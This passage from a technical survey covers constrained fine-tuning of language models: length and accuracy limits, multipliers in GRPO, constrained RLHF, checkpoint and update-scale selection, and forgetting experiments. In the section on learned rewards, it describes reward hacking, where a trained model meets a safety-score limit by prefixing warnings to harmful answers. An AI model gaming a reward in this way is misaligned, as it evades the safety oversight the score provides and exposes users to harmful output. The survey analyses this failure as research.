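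The constraint also had little advantage over a well-chosen penalty on Qwen3-4B. O1-Pruner, which uses a fixed penalty coefficient, reached 62.7% average accuracy with 1,394 tokens, while CRT reached 63.0% with 1,361. The gap was wider on the DeepSeek model, where the same penalty barely changed accuracy on the first two tests but saved only 12% of the tokens.

The limit applies to average accuracy, so accuracy on individual problems could still fall. Among the GSM8K problems on which the DeepSeek model's answers became shorter, its accuracy fell on 20%, rose on 24% and stayed the same on the rest. ThinkPrune, which trains under a length budget, lowered accuracy on 34% of such problems.

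The paper reports that primal-dual training oscillated or became too cautious when its settings were poor. On the DeepSeek model, average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 82.3% with a multiplier and to 84.5% with the first stage of CRT alone, at similar lengths. Most of the multiplier version's loss came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 84.4% to 79.2%. The second stage of CRT raised the average to 85.4%.

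One likely reason is that the method compares each answer's length with the current model's average for the same prompt, so the pressure to shorten doesn't fade as answers get shorter. A multiplier that adjusts too slowly then lets accuracy fall, while switching responds within one step. But this is a single comparison on one small model, and better tuning might have closed the gap. Switching also gives up the information a multiplier provides about how much a limit holds back the main objective.

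### Limiting length instead of accuracy

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set up the reverse problem. They maximise accuracy while keeping the average answer within a budget of B tokens, and they use a multiplier. When they charged each answer in proportion to its length minus B, the model collapsed into extremely short answers, because even answers within the budget scored better for being shorter. They therefore charge only for tokens over the budget:

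score = R − λ · max(0, length − B) / B.

They also cap λ. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ = 2, a correct answer of 3,500 tokens would score 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5, while a short wrong answer would score 0. Training would then favour short wrong answers over long correct ones. With answers of at most about 4,000 tokens, capping λ just under 1 prevents this.

On DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method cut tokens by 52% on four mathematics tests, while average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the budget cut tokens by only 33%, with 48.4% accuracy. On a second model, the method cut tokens by 71% and accuracy fell by 2.1 points. On AIME24, the two models lost 4 and 6 points. The training problem sets no limit on how far accuracy can fall, because accuracy is the objective rather than the constraint.

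### Multipliers inside the advantage

CRT has only one limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, enforce several at once with multipliers. They start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

(R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

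To add constraints, let C_k be 1 if an answer breaks rule k and 0 if it doesn't. The permitted share of violations is the limit. As in the proxy-Lagrangian, the weight on the reward, λ_0, and the multipliers add up to 1. The obvious next step is to combine everything into one score,

S = λ_0 · R − Σ λ_k · C_k,

and normalise that score within the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation of S can make the size of a multiplier λ irrelevant. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and two break a formatting rule. S then differs between answers only because of the rule, so the division cancels λ. The two answers that break the rule get an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 0.5. Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and each constraint separately, then apply the multipliers. With a multiplier of 0.01, the advantages become −0.017 and +0.006.

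They prove that, relative to separately normalised components, the combined version gives constraint k an effective weight of

λ_k · σ_k / σ_S,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of C_k in the group and σ_S that of the combined score. Changing one multiplier changes σ_S and so affects every other term.

Separate normalisation also causes distortion, because it changes the balance between reward and constraints even within one prompt and magnifies rare violations. For a single prompt, the combined version follows the Lagrangian's gradient exactly and changes only the length of the step. Its distortion arises across prompts, because σ_S varies between them. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original objective, so the support for it is mainly experimental.

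One experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. With weights fixed by hand, combined normalisation cut contact with lava to almost the minimum even at a weight of 0.01, as expected from the cancellation. With separate normalisation, contact fell gradually as the weight increased. When the multipliers could adapt, separate normalisation let violations rise to the permitted 1%, which made the goal easier to reach.

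In a more demanding test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to plan driving routes. The aims were progress and comfort, but the model had to follow three rules at least 99% of the time: cause no collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The table gives results on real scenes as percentages. Any scene with a serious violation gets an overall score of zero.

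| | No collision | Drivable area | Direction | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| Fixed equal weights | 90.8 | 66.1 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 49.0 |
| Multipliers, combined | 95.5 | 88.7 | 98.7 | 86.8 | 74.3 |
| Multipliers, separate | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 79.6 | 77.4 |

Training with fixed weights led to more progress but also more rule-breaking, while both constrained versions improved on all three rules. Neither reached 99% on any rule in testing, although their direction scores came close. A constrained version of PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate future rewards, did better on collisions (98.6%) and direction (99.4%) but worse on the drivable area (89.1%). On harder synthetic scenes, constrained PPO scored slightly higher overall than separate normalisation (53.6% versus 51.6%).

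Girgis and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 language models to give short answers to GSM8K problems, with minimum levels set for correctness, correct formatting and whole-number answers. They chose a lower correctness minimum for the smaller models so that the constraints could be met.

| Model size | Correctness floor | Test, separate | Test, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 64.0% |
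| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 75.1% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Every model met its floor on the training problems, but none did on new ones. With separate normalisation, the gap was 4 to 10 points after four passes through the training data. Constraining the real metric removes the mismatch between a surrogate and accuracy, but a model can still do worse on new questions than on the ones it trained on. A developer could set a higher floor, or could update the multipliers using questions that the model doesn't train on.

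Girgis and colleagues also warn that one infeasible floor can stall progress on all the others. This is a particular risk when the weights must add up to 1, because the infeasible floor's multiplier keeps rising and takes weight away from everything else.

### Constraints on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to score qualities that can't be checked automatically the way arithmetic can, such as whether an answer is helpful or harmless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied what happens when training optimizes such a score too far. The researchers used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. Past a certain point, raising the score from an imitating model can lower the score from the gold-standard model.

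In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. Two rewards measured how closely a reply matched a human reply in wording and in intent, and an average of other text-quality measures served as the true evaluation. They first found the level of each reward beyond which the true evaluation declined. They then trained the model to minimize its KL divergence from the original model, with the constraint that both rewards reach those levels.

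Constrained training did better than the usual weighted sum of rewards, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse. Finding good thresholds took either ten preliminary runs or a search during a single longer run, and both required some access to the true evaluation. Because the two scores interacted, thresholds estimated jointly worked better than those found for each score separately.

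The multipliers were unstable, so the researchers restricted them to a fixed range. They also had to reduce the optimiser's momentum, because the multipliers otherwise stayed high for too long after the model had met its constraints.

A later study, *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025), maximises one reward while requiring the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a set amount. An earlier method, from *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), calculates the multiplier before training. For a helpfulness score r, a safety score h and a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best conceivable model gives each answer a probability proportional to

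π_ref(y|x) · exp((r + λh)/β).

A developer can therefore predict the safety gain for any λ from the reference model's answers alone. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives a safe reply (h = 1, r = 0) half the time and an unsafe but more helpful one (h = 0, r = 1) the other half. The best model's odds of replying safely are then e^(λ−1), so a developer who wants safe replies 70% of the time needs λ = 1 + log(7/3), or about 1.85.

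That prediction assumes a model that can represent any set of probabilities. A real network only approximates this ideal, so its results may exceed or fall short of the prediction. The 2025 method instead alternates between training the model and adjusting the multiplier based on the network's actual results.

If the same learned model scores safety in both training and testing, a gain that matches the requirement shows that training can raise that model's scores by a chosen amount. It is much weaker evidence that people would find the answers safer by a corresponding amount.

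A constraint on a learned score works only as well as the reward model that produces the score. If the reward model rates any answer that opens with a warning as safe, the model being trained can meet the limit by adding warnings to harmful answers. The multiplier then falls to zero because the measured violation is gone, and a tighter limit would produce more warnings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a reward tracks true quality less well as training moves a model beyond the range where the reward is reliable, so a reward model that was accurate on the reference model's answers may be inaccurate later in the run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final model with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts.

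Constraining a flawed score does have one advantage over maximising it, because the pressure to exploit the reward model's errors stops once the model reaches the threshold. Training with a fixed weight keeps rewarding higher scores until it ends.

### Replay with adaptive weights but no limit

All these methods constrain behaviour on the prompts used for training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, address the problem of losing abilities in other domains. Their method, RECAP, mixes examples of general skills into reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and adjusts the weight on each objective during training. It measures how fast each objective's loss is falling and how much it fluctuates:

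- c_k = average loss over the previous window of steps / average loss over the current window
- i_k = variation in the loss, relative to its average level

Each objective's weight is proportional to exp((c_k + i_k)/T), where T is 5 by default. An objective that has stopped changing has c_k near 1 and i_k near 0, so it gets a low weight. This shifts weight from easily learned rewards, such as correct formatting, to reasoning accuracy, which fluctuates more.

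These weights resemble multipliers but don't depend on any tolerance or reference level. If a replayed skill settled 10 points below its starting level, RECAP would treat it as converged. A skill's weight can even fall as the skill gets worse. If its loss jumps from 0.5 in one window to 0.6 in the next, c_k is 0.83 and i_k about 0.06, for a total of 0.90, compared with 1.00 for a skill that isn't changing. A multiplier would rise in both cases until the skill was back within its limit.

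In practice the weights may not differ much. With T at 5, an objective that scores 1.3 gets only 6% more weight than one that scores 1.0.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone cut the model's score for outlining objects in images from 65.1 to 57.6, even though reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised training. Training with RECAP instead raised the score from 65.1 to 67.2. The RECAP model scored above the starting model on all nine benchmarks, and on mathematics it roughly matched or exceeded the model trained only on reasoning.

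Much of the protection came from replay. Replay kept the outlining score at 65.2 with equal weights and at 66.8 when done in proportion to dataset size. Adaptive weights mattered more for reasoning. On MathVerse, a visual mathematics test, equal weights scored 36.1 and RECAP scored 40.8. RECAP preserved the tested abilities, but a developer couldn't have specified in advance how large a loss to accept.

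### Which studies protect a separate domain

| Study | What training improves | What it limits | Protects a separate domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* | Brevity | Loss of accuracy on the same problems | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematical accuracy | Answer length | No |
| Girgis and colleagues | Driving progress and comfort, or brevity | Errors and rule-breaking on the same tasks | No |
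| Moskovitz and colleagues | Closeness to the original model | Two reward scores on the same conversations | No |
| *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* | Reward | Safety score of the same answers | No |
| Phan and colleagues | Reasoning | Nothing | Yes |

Liu and colleagues tested general knowledge and logical reasoning after training on mathematics and report that accuracy was maintained, but this was not due to their constraint. None of the studies constrains measured accuracy in a separate protected domain.

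The estimator would allow that combination. At each step, the model would also answer prompts from the protected domain, and a multiplier or a switching rule would adjust training based on its accuracy there. With as many protected prompts as target prompts, and answers of similar length, the model would have to generate about twice as much text as it would for the target prompts alone.

A tight tolerance would also be hard to maintain, because a model that is still good at the protected task produces few informative groups. If it answers each protected prompt correctly 98% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 answers are entirely correct and contribute no gradient. At 90% accuracy, only 19% are entirely correct. The training signal is therefore weakest while the drop in accuracy is still small.

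## Selection experiments: choosing settings and checkpoints by measured scores

A developer can also limit a measured loss without putting the limit into training at all. The method is to train several candidate models in the ordinary way, test each one on the target and on the protected capabilities, discard those that lose more than the tolerance, and keep the one with the largest gain. If candidate c gains G_c on the target and loses F_c on the protected tests, the rule is

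maximise G_c subject to F_c ≤ ε, over the candidates c = 1, …, N.

The candidates can differ in learning rate, training data or random seed, or they can be checkpoints saved during a single run. The starting model counts as a candidate with no gain and no loss, so at least one candidate always meets a relative limit. The rule needs no gradient and works with any training method. In the earlier example with three runs, no penalty coefficient selected run C, but this rule selects it directly, provided that someone has trained it.

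### Training settings as candidates

Joshi and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen2.5-7B on three target tasks: multiple-choice chemistry questions, software tool calls, and American bar exam questions. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried all 21 combinations of seven learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and three batch sizes (the number of examples in each step), each with three random seeds and two passes through the data. They also tried self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and learns to match the token probabilities that a second model assigns to it. The second model is a slowly updated copy of the first that can also see an example answer. An extra setting for this copy doubled the number of candidates to 42.

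The limit applied to average accuracy over nine categories, including coding, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts. Joshi and colleagues chose settings on one part of each test and reported scores on the rest, except for tool use, where the test had only 97 questions and they used all of them for both purposes. The table shows the gain on the target in percentage points. The last column shows the gain under a different rule, which maximises the gain minus the average loss, with that loss in brackets.

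| Target and method | Loss at most 2 | Loss at most 3 | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, supervised | 34.6 | 35.6 | 34.6 (1.4) |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 31.2 | 36.0 | 37.0 (3.2) |
| Tool use, supervised | 25.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 (2.8) |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 (2.1) |
| Bar exam, supervised | 7.3 | 7.3 | 23.3 (9.9) |
| Bar exam, self-distillation | 8.6 | 18.5 | 26.7 (5.4) |

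Even the 2-point limit on losses reduced gains only slightly on chemistry and tool use, but it ruled out most of the possible gain on the bar exam. There, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points under both the 2-point and 3-point limits, compared with 23.3 points if the developer accepted a loss of 9.9. Self-distillation gained more than twice as much under the 3-point limit as under the 2-point limit.

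A multiplier would estimate how much the target improves as the tolerance loosens. Here the estimate for the bar exam would be 9.9 points per point of tolerance with self-distillation and zero with supervised training. The zero only means that no better supervised setting fell between the two limits. With so few candidates, a small change in the tolerance can make a large difference or none, so it helps to compare the best gains under several tolerances before choosing one.

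Most of the variation in damage came from the learning rate. In a separate test, Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. With a high learning rate and large batches, the model gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other abilities. With a learning rate one-fifth as high and smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing on average. This result also bears on the dispute over whether training on a model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had also found, in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general abilities.

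Developers who tune only for the target score can easily miss settings that give slightly less gain but much less loss elsewhere. On chemistry, choosing the supervised setting with the highest target score, rather than the one with the highest gain minus loss, increased the gain by 2.2 points and the loss elsewhere by 7.1 points.

### What the average limit let through

The supervised chemistry model that gained 34.6 points lost only 1.4 points on average, but its score for following instructions fell by 9.0 points. A 5.8-point rise in coding partly offset that fall in the average. The self-distilled tool-use model in the last column lost 2.1 points on average and 12.7 on following instructions. Both models would have failed a separate 3-point limit on losses in each category. After supervised training on the bar exam, a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, had also lost far more in one category (19.6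 points in mathematics) than on average (5.3 points).

The measured loss also depended on the type of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on free-form tests, depending on the task and method, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Multiple-choice tests take little compute to run, but a developer who screened candidates with them alone would have missed most of the damage.

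*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) reports an even more extreme case. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions reduced its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 93.0% to 1.1%. Its average over nine benchmarks fell by only 7.6 points, because its score on a commonsense test rose from 50.6% to 87.8%. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each, and 13 of the 14 resulting models lost at least 3 points on some benchmark, even though large improvements outnumbered large losses overall.

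### Fewer runs and fewer tests

Every candidate needs a training run and a full set of tests, and the tests can take more computation than the training. Joshi and colleagues estimate that self-distillation needs 1.9 times as much computation as supervised training, but only 1.3 times as much once testing is included. If these totals cover only training and testing, testing accounts for about two-thirds of the computation for a supervised candidate.

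Scoring only the three categories described earlier would require less evaluation than scoring all nine, and it led to the same choices. This set was one of 23, out of 84 possible sets of three, that matched the full suite on chemistry for both training methods.

However, all these choices maximised gain minus loss, so they depended only on how the candidates compared with one another. A limit on loss depends on the size of the loss, which the short list can misestimate. By the published test scores, the self-distilled bar-exam model in the last column lost 5.4 points over all nine categories but only 2.9 over the three on the short list. The model would have met a 3-point limit on the short list, although its instruction-following score fell by 23 points. A safer procedure is to rank the candidates with the short list, then run the full suite on the winner before accepting it.

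Joshi and colleagues also shortened the search over settings. Their method starts with the smallest batch size and the middle of seven learning rates. If the average loss is above 2 points, it tries a lower rate next, and otherwise a higher one, so three trials are enough to search all seven. A fourth trial checks whether a larger batch helps. Applied to the results they already had, this method needed four settings instead of 21 and found the best ones for chemistry and tool use, as judged by gain minus loss. On the bar exam, its choice was 2.72 points worse by that measure, probably because the best setting loses 9.9 points and the method moves to lower rates when the loss exceeds 2. A developer with a firm 2-point limit would want it to do that.

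### Scaling a finished update

A single finished run can supply more candidates without further training. If Δ is the total change that fine-tuning made to the weights, then

θ(s) = θ_ref + s · Δ

gives the starting model at s = 0, the fine-tuned model at s = 1, and a new candidate at every value between. Suppose that both losses follow a parabola along this line, with the protected loss lowest at s = 0 and the target loss lowest at s = 1. A model at scale s then keeps 2s − s² of the gain and s² of the damage. Halving the update keeps 75% of the gain and only 25% of the damage.

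If accuracy followed the same curves, halving the supervised bar-exam update would change a gain of 23.3 points and a drop of 9.9 into a gain of about 17 and a drop of about 2.5. That would more than double the best supervised gain within the 3-point limit. This estimate is rough because accuracy may not follow loss, but checking it would take only one more set of tests.

Halving the scale brought the GSM8K score of Abro and Tahir's medical model back up from 1.1% to 85.9%, while its medical accuracy stayed at 75%, up from 63% before fine-tuning. Its GSM8K score was still 7 points below the original model's, so meeting a 2-point limit on mathematics would require an even smaller scale. Abro and Tahir used one-half throughout and did not tune the scale to meet a particular limit.

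Scaling an update uniformly shrinks its useful parts along with its harmful ones. In the earlier two-weight example, fine-tuning ended at x = 1/6 and z = 5/6, and only z affected the old task. Keeping the old task's loss below 0.05 would require a scale of about 0.38, which lowers the target loss only from 0.50 to 0.19. The model at x = 1, z = 0 has no loss on either task, but scaling this update cannot produce it.

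Abro and Tahir's own method, DG-Hard, breaks each layer's change into components, keeps the large ones and drops the small ones, on the theory that the small ones are mostly noise from training. It kept 73% of the improvements that fine-tuning had produced outside the target, compared with 56% for halving, and repaired a similar share of the damage. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, halving gave the better balance on four of the seven tasks and DG-Hard on only one. DG-Hard has no setting for how much loss to allow, so a developer with a limit would measure its output like any other candidate.

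Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, chose the scale by a constrained rule. The model was a small one, Qwen3.5-2B, trained to play dialogue games such as Wordle. Li placed the floor on the target and maximised the protected score:

maximise the general score at s subject to the game score at s being at least C_min.

The rule selected s = 0.85. In the official evaluation of the competition Li entered, the game score rose from 10.7 to 38.9, and the general score fell slightly, from 44.24 to 44.14.

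The general score stayed stable because large changes in its five parts offset each other. One reasoning test rose from 0 to 30.5, while the other four tests all fell, by an average of 7.4 points. The score for following instructions dropped from 68.5 to 51.9. Li acknowledges that protecting every ability would require a separate minimum score for each. Scaling also undid some of the training. In three Wordle test games where the unscaled model had obeyed the rules, the scaled model went back to guessing words of the wrong length and forfeited all three.

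A limit on regressions is closer to what a developer with existing users would need. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, fine-tuned models on logic questions and considered scales of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For each scale, they measured the share of previously solved questions that the model now got wrong and calculated an upper confidence bound on that share. They choose the largest scale at which the bound is at most 10%, provided it is also at most 10% at every smaller scale. If no scale qualifies, they keep the original model.

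The bound makes the rule cautious. With 200 previously solved questions and an overall confidence level of 95%, 10 regressions would pass but 12 (only 6%) would fail. The rule kept the full update for 17 of 24 fine-tuned models. The number of models with more than 10% regressions on the final test fell from four to one, which had 10.11%. But the average gain was only 0.4 points higher than with a fixed scale of 0.75, a difference within the margin of error.

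When candidates' scores differ only slightly, the highest score may not identify a better model. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a small language model averaged 0.4141 on six tests before fine-tuning and 0.4137 after. A scale of 0.875 gave 0.4150, but 0.75 gave 0.4133, which is lower than the scores before and after fine-tuning. This uneven pattern probably reflects noise. Comparing the scores still prevented the release of a model with a lower measured average than its predecessor.

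### A threshold that protects correct answers

A developer can add the ability to decline questions by selecting a single threshold, without changing the model's weights. Zhang started from a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model already fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about images. A small classifier uses the model's raw scores for every possible first token of its answer to estimate how answerable the question is. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above".

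A higher threshold catches more unanswerable questions but also vetoes more correct answers. The right threshold is simple to find because the veto can never turn a correct answer into a different wrong option, and the number of lost answers can only grow as the threshold rises. Zhang ran the model on 2,406 answerable questions and picked the highest threshold that kept the number of vetoed correct answers within a set limit. A limit of 0.5% allows 12. If the limit changes, a new threshold can be chosen from the same scores without further training.

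The table shows the results on new questions.

| Budget for lost answers | Correct answers lost, out of 5,626 questions | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 0 | 54.6% |
| 0% | 0 | 61.9% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 66.8% |
| 0.25% | 5 | 71.8% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 74.1% |
| 1% | 70 | 82.9% |
| None (the classifier's default threshold) | 298 | 92.2% |

The loss stayed within every budget except the last, where 70 lost answers amounted to 1.24%. Only the zero budget has a guarantee. The calibration questions belonged to 183 groups of related images. A new group from the same source is no more likely than any of the others to contain the lowest estimate for a correctly answered question. The system can lose a correct answer in the new group only if that group contains the lowest estimate, so the probability of a loss there is at most 1 in 184. The guarantee covers one new group at a time,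 so losses can still occur over a whole test. With the zero budget, the system lost 2 and 4 correct answers on two models without the earlier fine-tuning.

Zhang then froze the thresholds and tried them on 912 answerable questions about science diagrams. The model lost no correct answers under either the zero budget or the 0.5% budget. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 21.7% to 41.8% under the zero budget and 66.1% under the 0.5% budget.

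Retraining the model to decline questions caught more of them than the veto did. The retrained model declined 87.5% on the main test, but it lost 140 correct answers and repaired 33 wrong ones. The veto makes no such repairs, but it lets the developer directly set a limit on lost correct answers. That limit covers only questions the fine-tuned model answered correctly, so it doesn't count the 29 of the original model's correct answers that were already lost in fine-tuning.

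The same calibration could in principle control a switch between two models. A classifier would send a question to the fine-tuned model only if the question seemed to belong to the target domain, and the developer would set the classifier's threshold by counting the correct answers lost through switching. As with a random mixture, the developer would have to run both models.

### When no candidate is good enough

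Selection can only choose among the candidates it is given. Of the 21 supervised settings for the bar exam, none that lost less than 3 points elsewhere gained more than 7.3, and the selection rule doesn't show how to produce one that would. Training with multipliers, by contrast, uses each measured violation of the limit to adjust the next training steps. A failed selection is also weak evidence that no better model exists, since self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the same data under the same limit.

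Adding limits makes suitable candidates rarer. If half of all candidates met each of nine limits, and the limits were unrelated, only one in 512 would meet them all. The strong correlations between categories that Joshi and colleagues found would improve those odds, but a developer who replaces one average limit with nine separate ones will probably still need more candidates. Testing many candidates on the same questions also favours those that scored well by chance, so the winner needs a final test on new questions.

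For a large model, 21 full training runs may take too much compute. Checkpoints saved during one run and scaled versions of its update take less compute to produce, though each still needs testing. Selection can also follow constrained training. A few runs with multipliers and different tolerances would supply candidates close to the limit, and developers would then use the measured scores to choose which of them, if any, to release.

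## Controlled tests of whether new learning must cost old abilities

When every run that improves the target domain damages another ability, the two abilities may conflict, or the training method may be causing the damage. The search over bar-exam settings could not distinguish between these explanations. Controlled experiments can help by changing one factor at a time, such as the model's spare capacity, the source of the training answers or which weights training can change.

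### Models with and without spare capacity

Marek and colleagues tested the effect of limited capacity using a language model with only 6 million parameters. They pretrained it on various mixes of English and Spanish web text until it stopped improving. No mix produced a low loss on both languages, because the model was too small to learn both well.

They then fine-tuned two pretrained models of this size on Spanish. One had seen about 20 tokens per parameter in pretraining, or 120 million in total, which is close to the most efficient use of a fixed computing budget. The other had seen about 17,000 per parameter, or 100 billion in total. Both received the same protection, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, measured on text that the original model had written:

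total loss = Spanish loss + λ · KL divergence.

The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second faced a tradeoff in which a larger λ preserved more English but limited its gains in Spanish, and a smaller λ did the reverse. A tighter limit on English losses would therefore have barely affected the first model's Spanish gains but reduced the second's.

Language models store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so this one could hold about 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes. After 100 billion tokens, it had little room left, and new information had to replace old. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) proves that if independent tasks together need more bits than a model can store, performance on at least one must fall to chance. But English and Spanish share a lot of structure, so a model can learn both with less capacity than two independent tasks would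 need.

The heavily trained model also started out better at English, so it had more to lose. To check that this wasn't the whole explanation, Marek and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned each until it reached a fixed Spanish loss or had made 100 passes through the data. The larger models forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the Spanish target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target. This looks like the two-task conflict described earlier, though failed runs can't prove that the conflict exists.

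In another experiment, they pretrained models on general web text and fine-tuned them on mathematical text. They measured forgetting by how much pretraining it wasted, so a score of 90% means the fine-tuned model predicts the web text only as well as a model pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Larger models again forgot less, but a KL penalty with λ = 10 reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Most of the forgetting from ordinary fine-tuning was therefore avoidable in these models, and limited capacity accounted for the rest.

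### Replay without the old data

A KL penalty needs text on which to compare the old and new models, and few developers have the data used to pretrain an open model. Marek and colleagues had the original model generate it. If x is text sampled from the original model, then

average of −log p_new(x) = D(p_old‖p_new) + a constant.

Ordinary next-token training on the generated text therefore lowers the KL divergence on average, but more noisily than a direct KL penalty, because each sample has only one next token as the target at each position.

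In a small demonstration, a 2-million-parameter model learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, the model forgot none of them.

They also pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether it used real or generated text. Next-token training on replayed text did only slightly worse. LoRA learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

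Only one of the experiments used a released model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. When given only the marker that opens a text, this chat model wrote passages resembling pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report and some Python code. A KL penalty on such passages almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on public text used to train a different model, OLMo 3.

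But next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no protection. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training forced the model to learn another kind of text, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. This may also be why replaying web text made Gemma-3-1B forget more in the CurvDelta experiments.

Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss without further reducing forgetting. Replay allowed a high rate, and therefore a short run, with little forgetting.

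### Does the training method decide?

These experiments used supervised training. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model trains on its own answers. As described earlier, Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. The difference was largest in mathematics.

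They looked for the cause in a much smaller network, trained on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured forgetting by its accuracy on clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different models could score perfectly.

Suppose the network assigns an even digit a probability of 0.4 for the label 4, 0.2 for the label 0, and 0.4 for odd labels. Removing the odd labels and scaling up the rest gives 0.67 for 4 and 0.33 for 0, so the new model's label is always correct. The KL divergence from the new model to the old is log(1/0.6) = 0.51. Supervised training on a dataset that labels every even digit 0 also produces a perfect model, but its divergence is log(1/0.2) = 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct answers and rescaling them gives the smallest divergence of any perfect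 solution. They also show that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect solution the model can represent.

The close link between KL divergence and forgetting described earlier (R² = 0.96) was measured in this network. Measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

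They also separated two features of reinforcement learning: training on the model's own answers and learning from wrong ones. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved about as much of its old abilities as full reinforcement learning did. Training on both right and wrong answers written by other models caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised training. The source of the answers therefore seemed to matter more than the use of wrong ones.

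*Retaining by Doing* reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. The table shows the gain on the target task, then the average change on other tests, both in percentage points. Countdown is a puzzle where the solver uses arithmetic to reach a given number.

| Target | Llama 8B, supervised | Llama 8B, reinforcement | Qwen 7B, supervised | Qwen 7B, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
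| Following instructions (IFEval) | +25.2, −27.8 | +18.4, −3.4 | +24.2, −5.6 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +11.1, −38.5 | +14.6, +0.2 | +9.4, −14.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +60.4, +0.5 | +10.4, −29.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, so the penalty doesn't explain most of the retention. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass.

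### Why the two KL results differ

*Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. The 0.96 is an R², the share of variation explained, so the comparable figure is 0.52 squared, or 0.27, which is even further below 0.96.

Much of the difference between 0.96 and 0.52 probably comes from pooling different tasks. The 0.96 comes from one small network learning one task, with about 500 runs and checkpoints for each training method. The 0.52 comes from 18 runs that combine two small language models, three tasks and three methods, with each divergence estimated from 100 examples. The largest divergence was 61 for instruction-following and 1,255 for Countdown, but the largest losses were similar, at 26 and 30 points. Within each task, the published figures give correlations of 0.75 for instruction-following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

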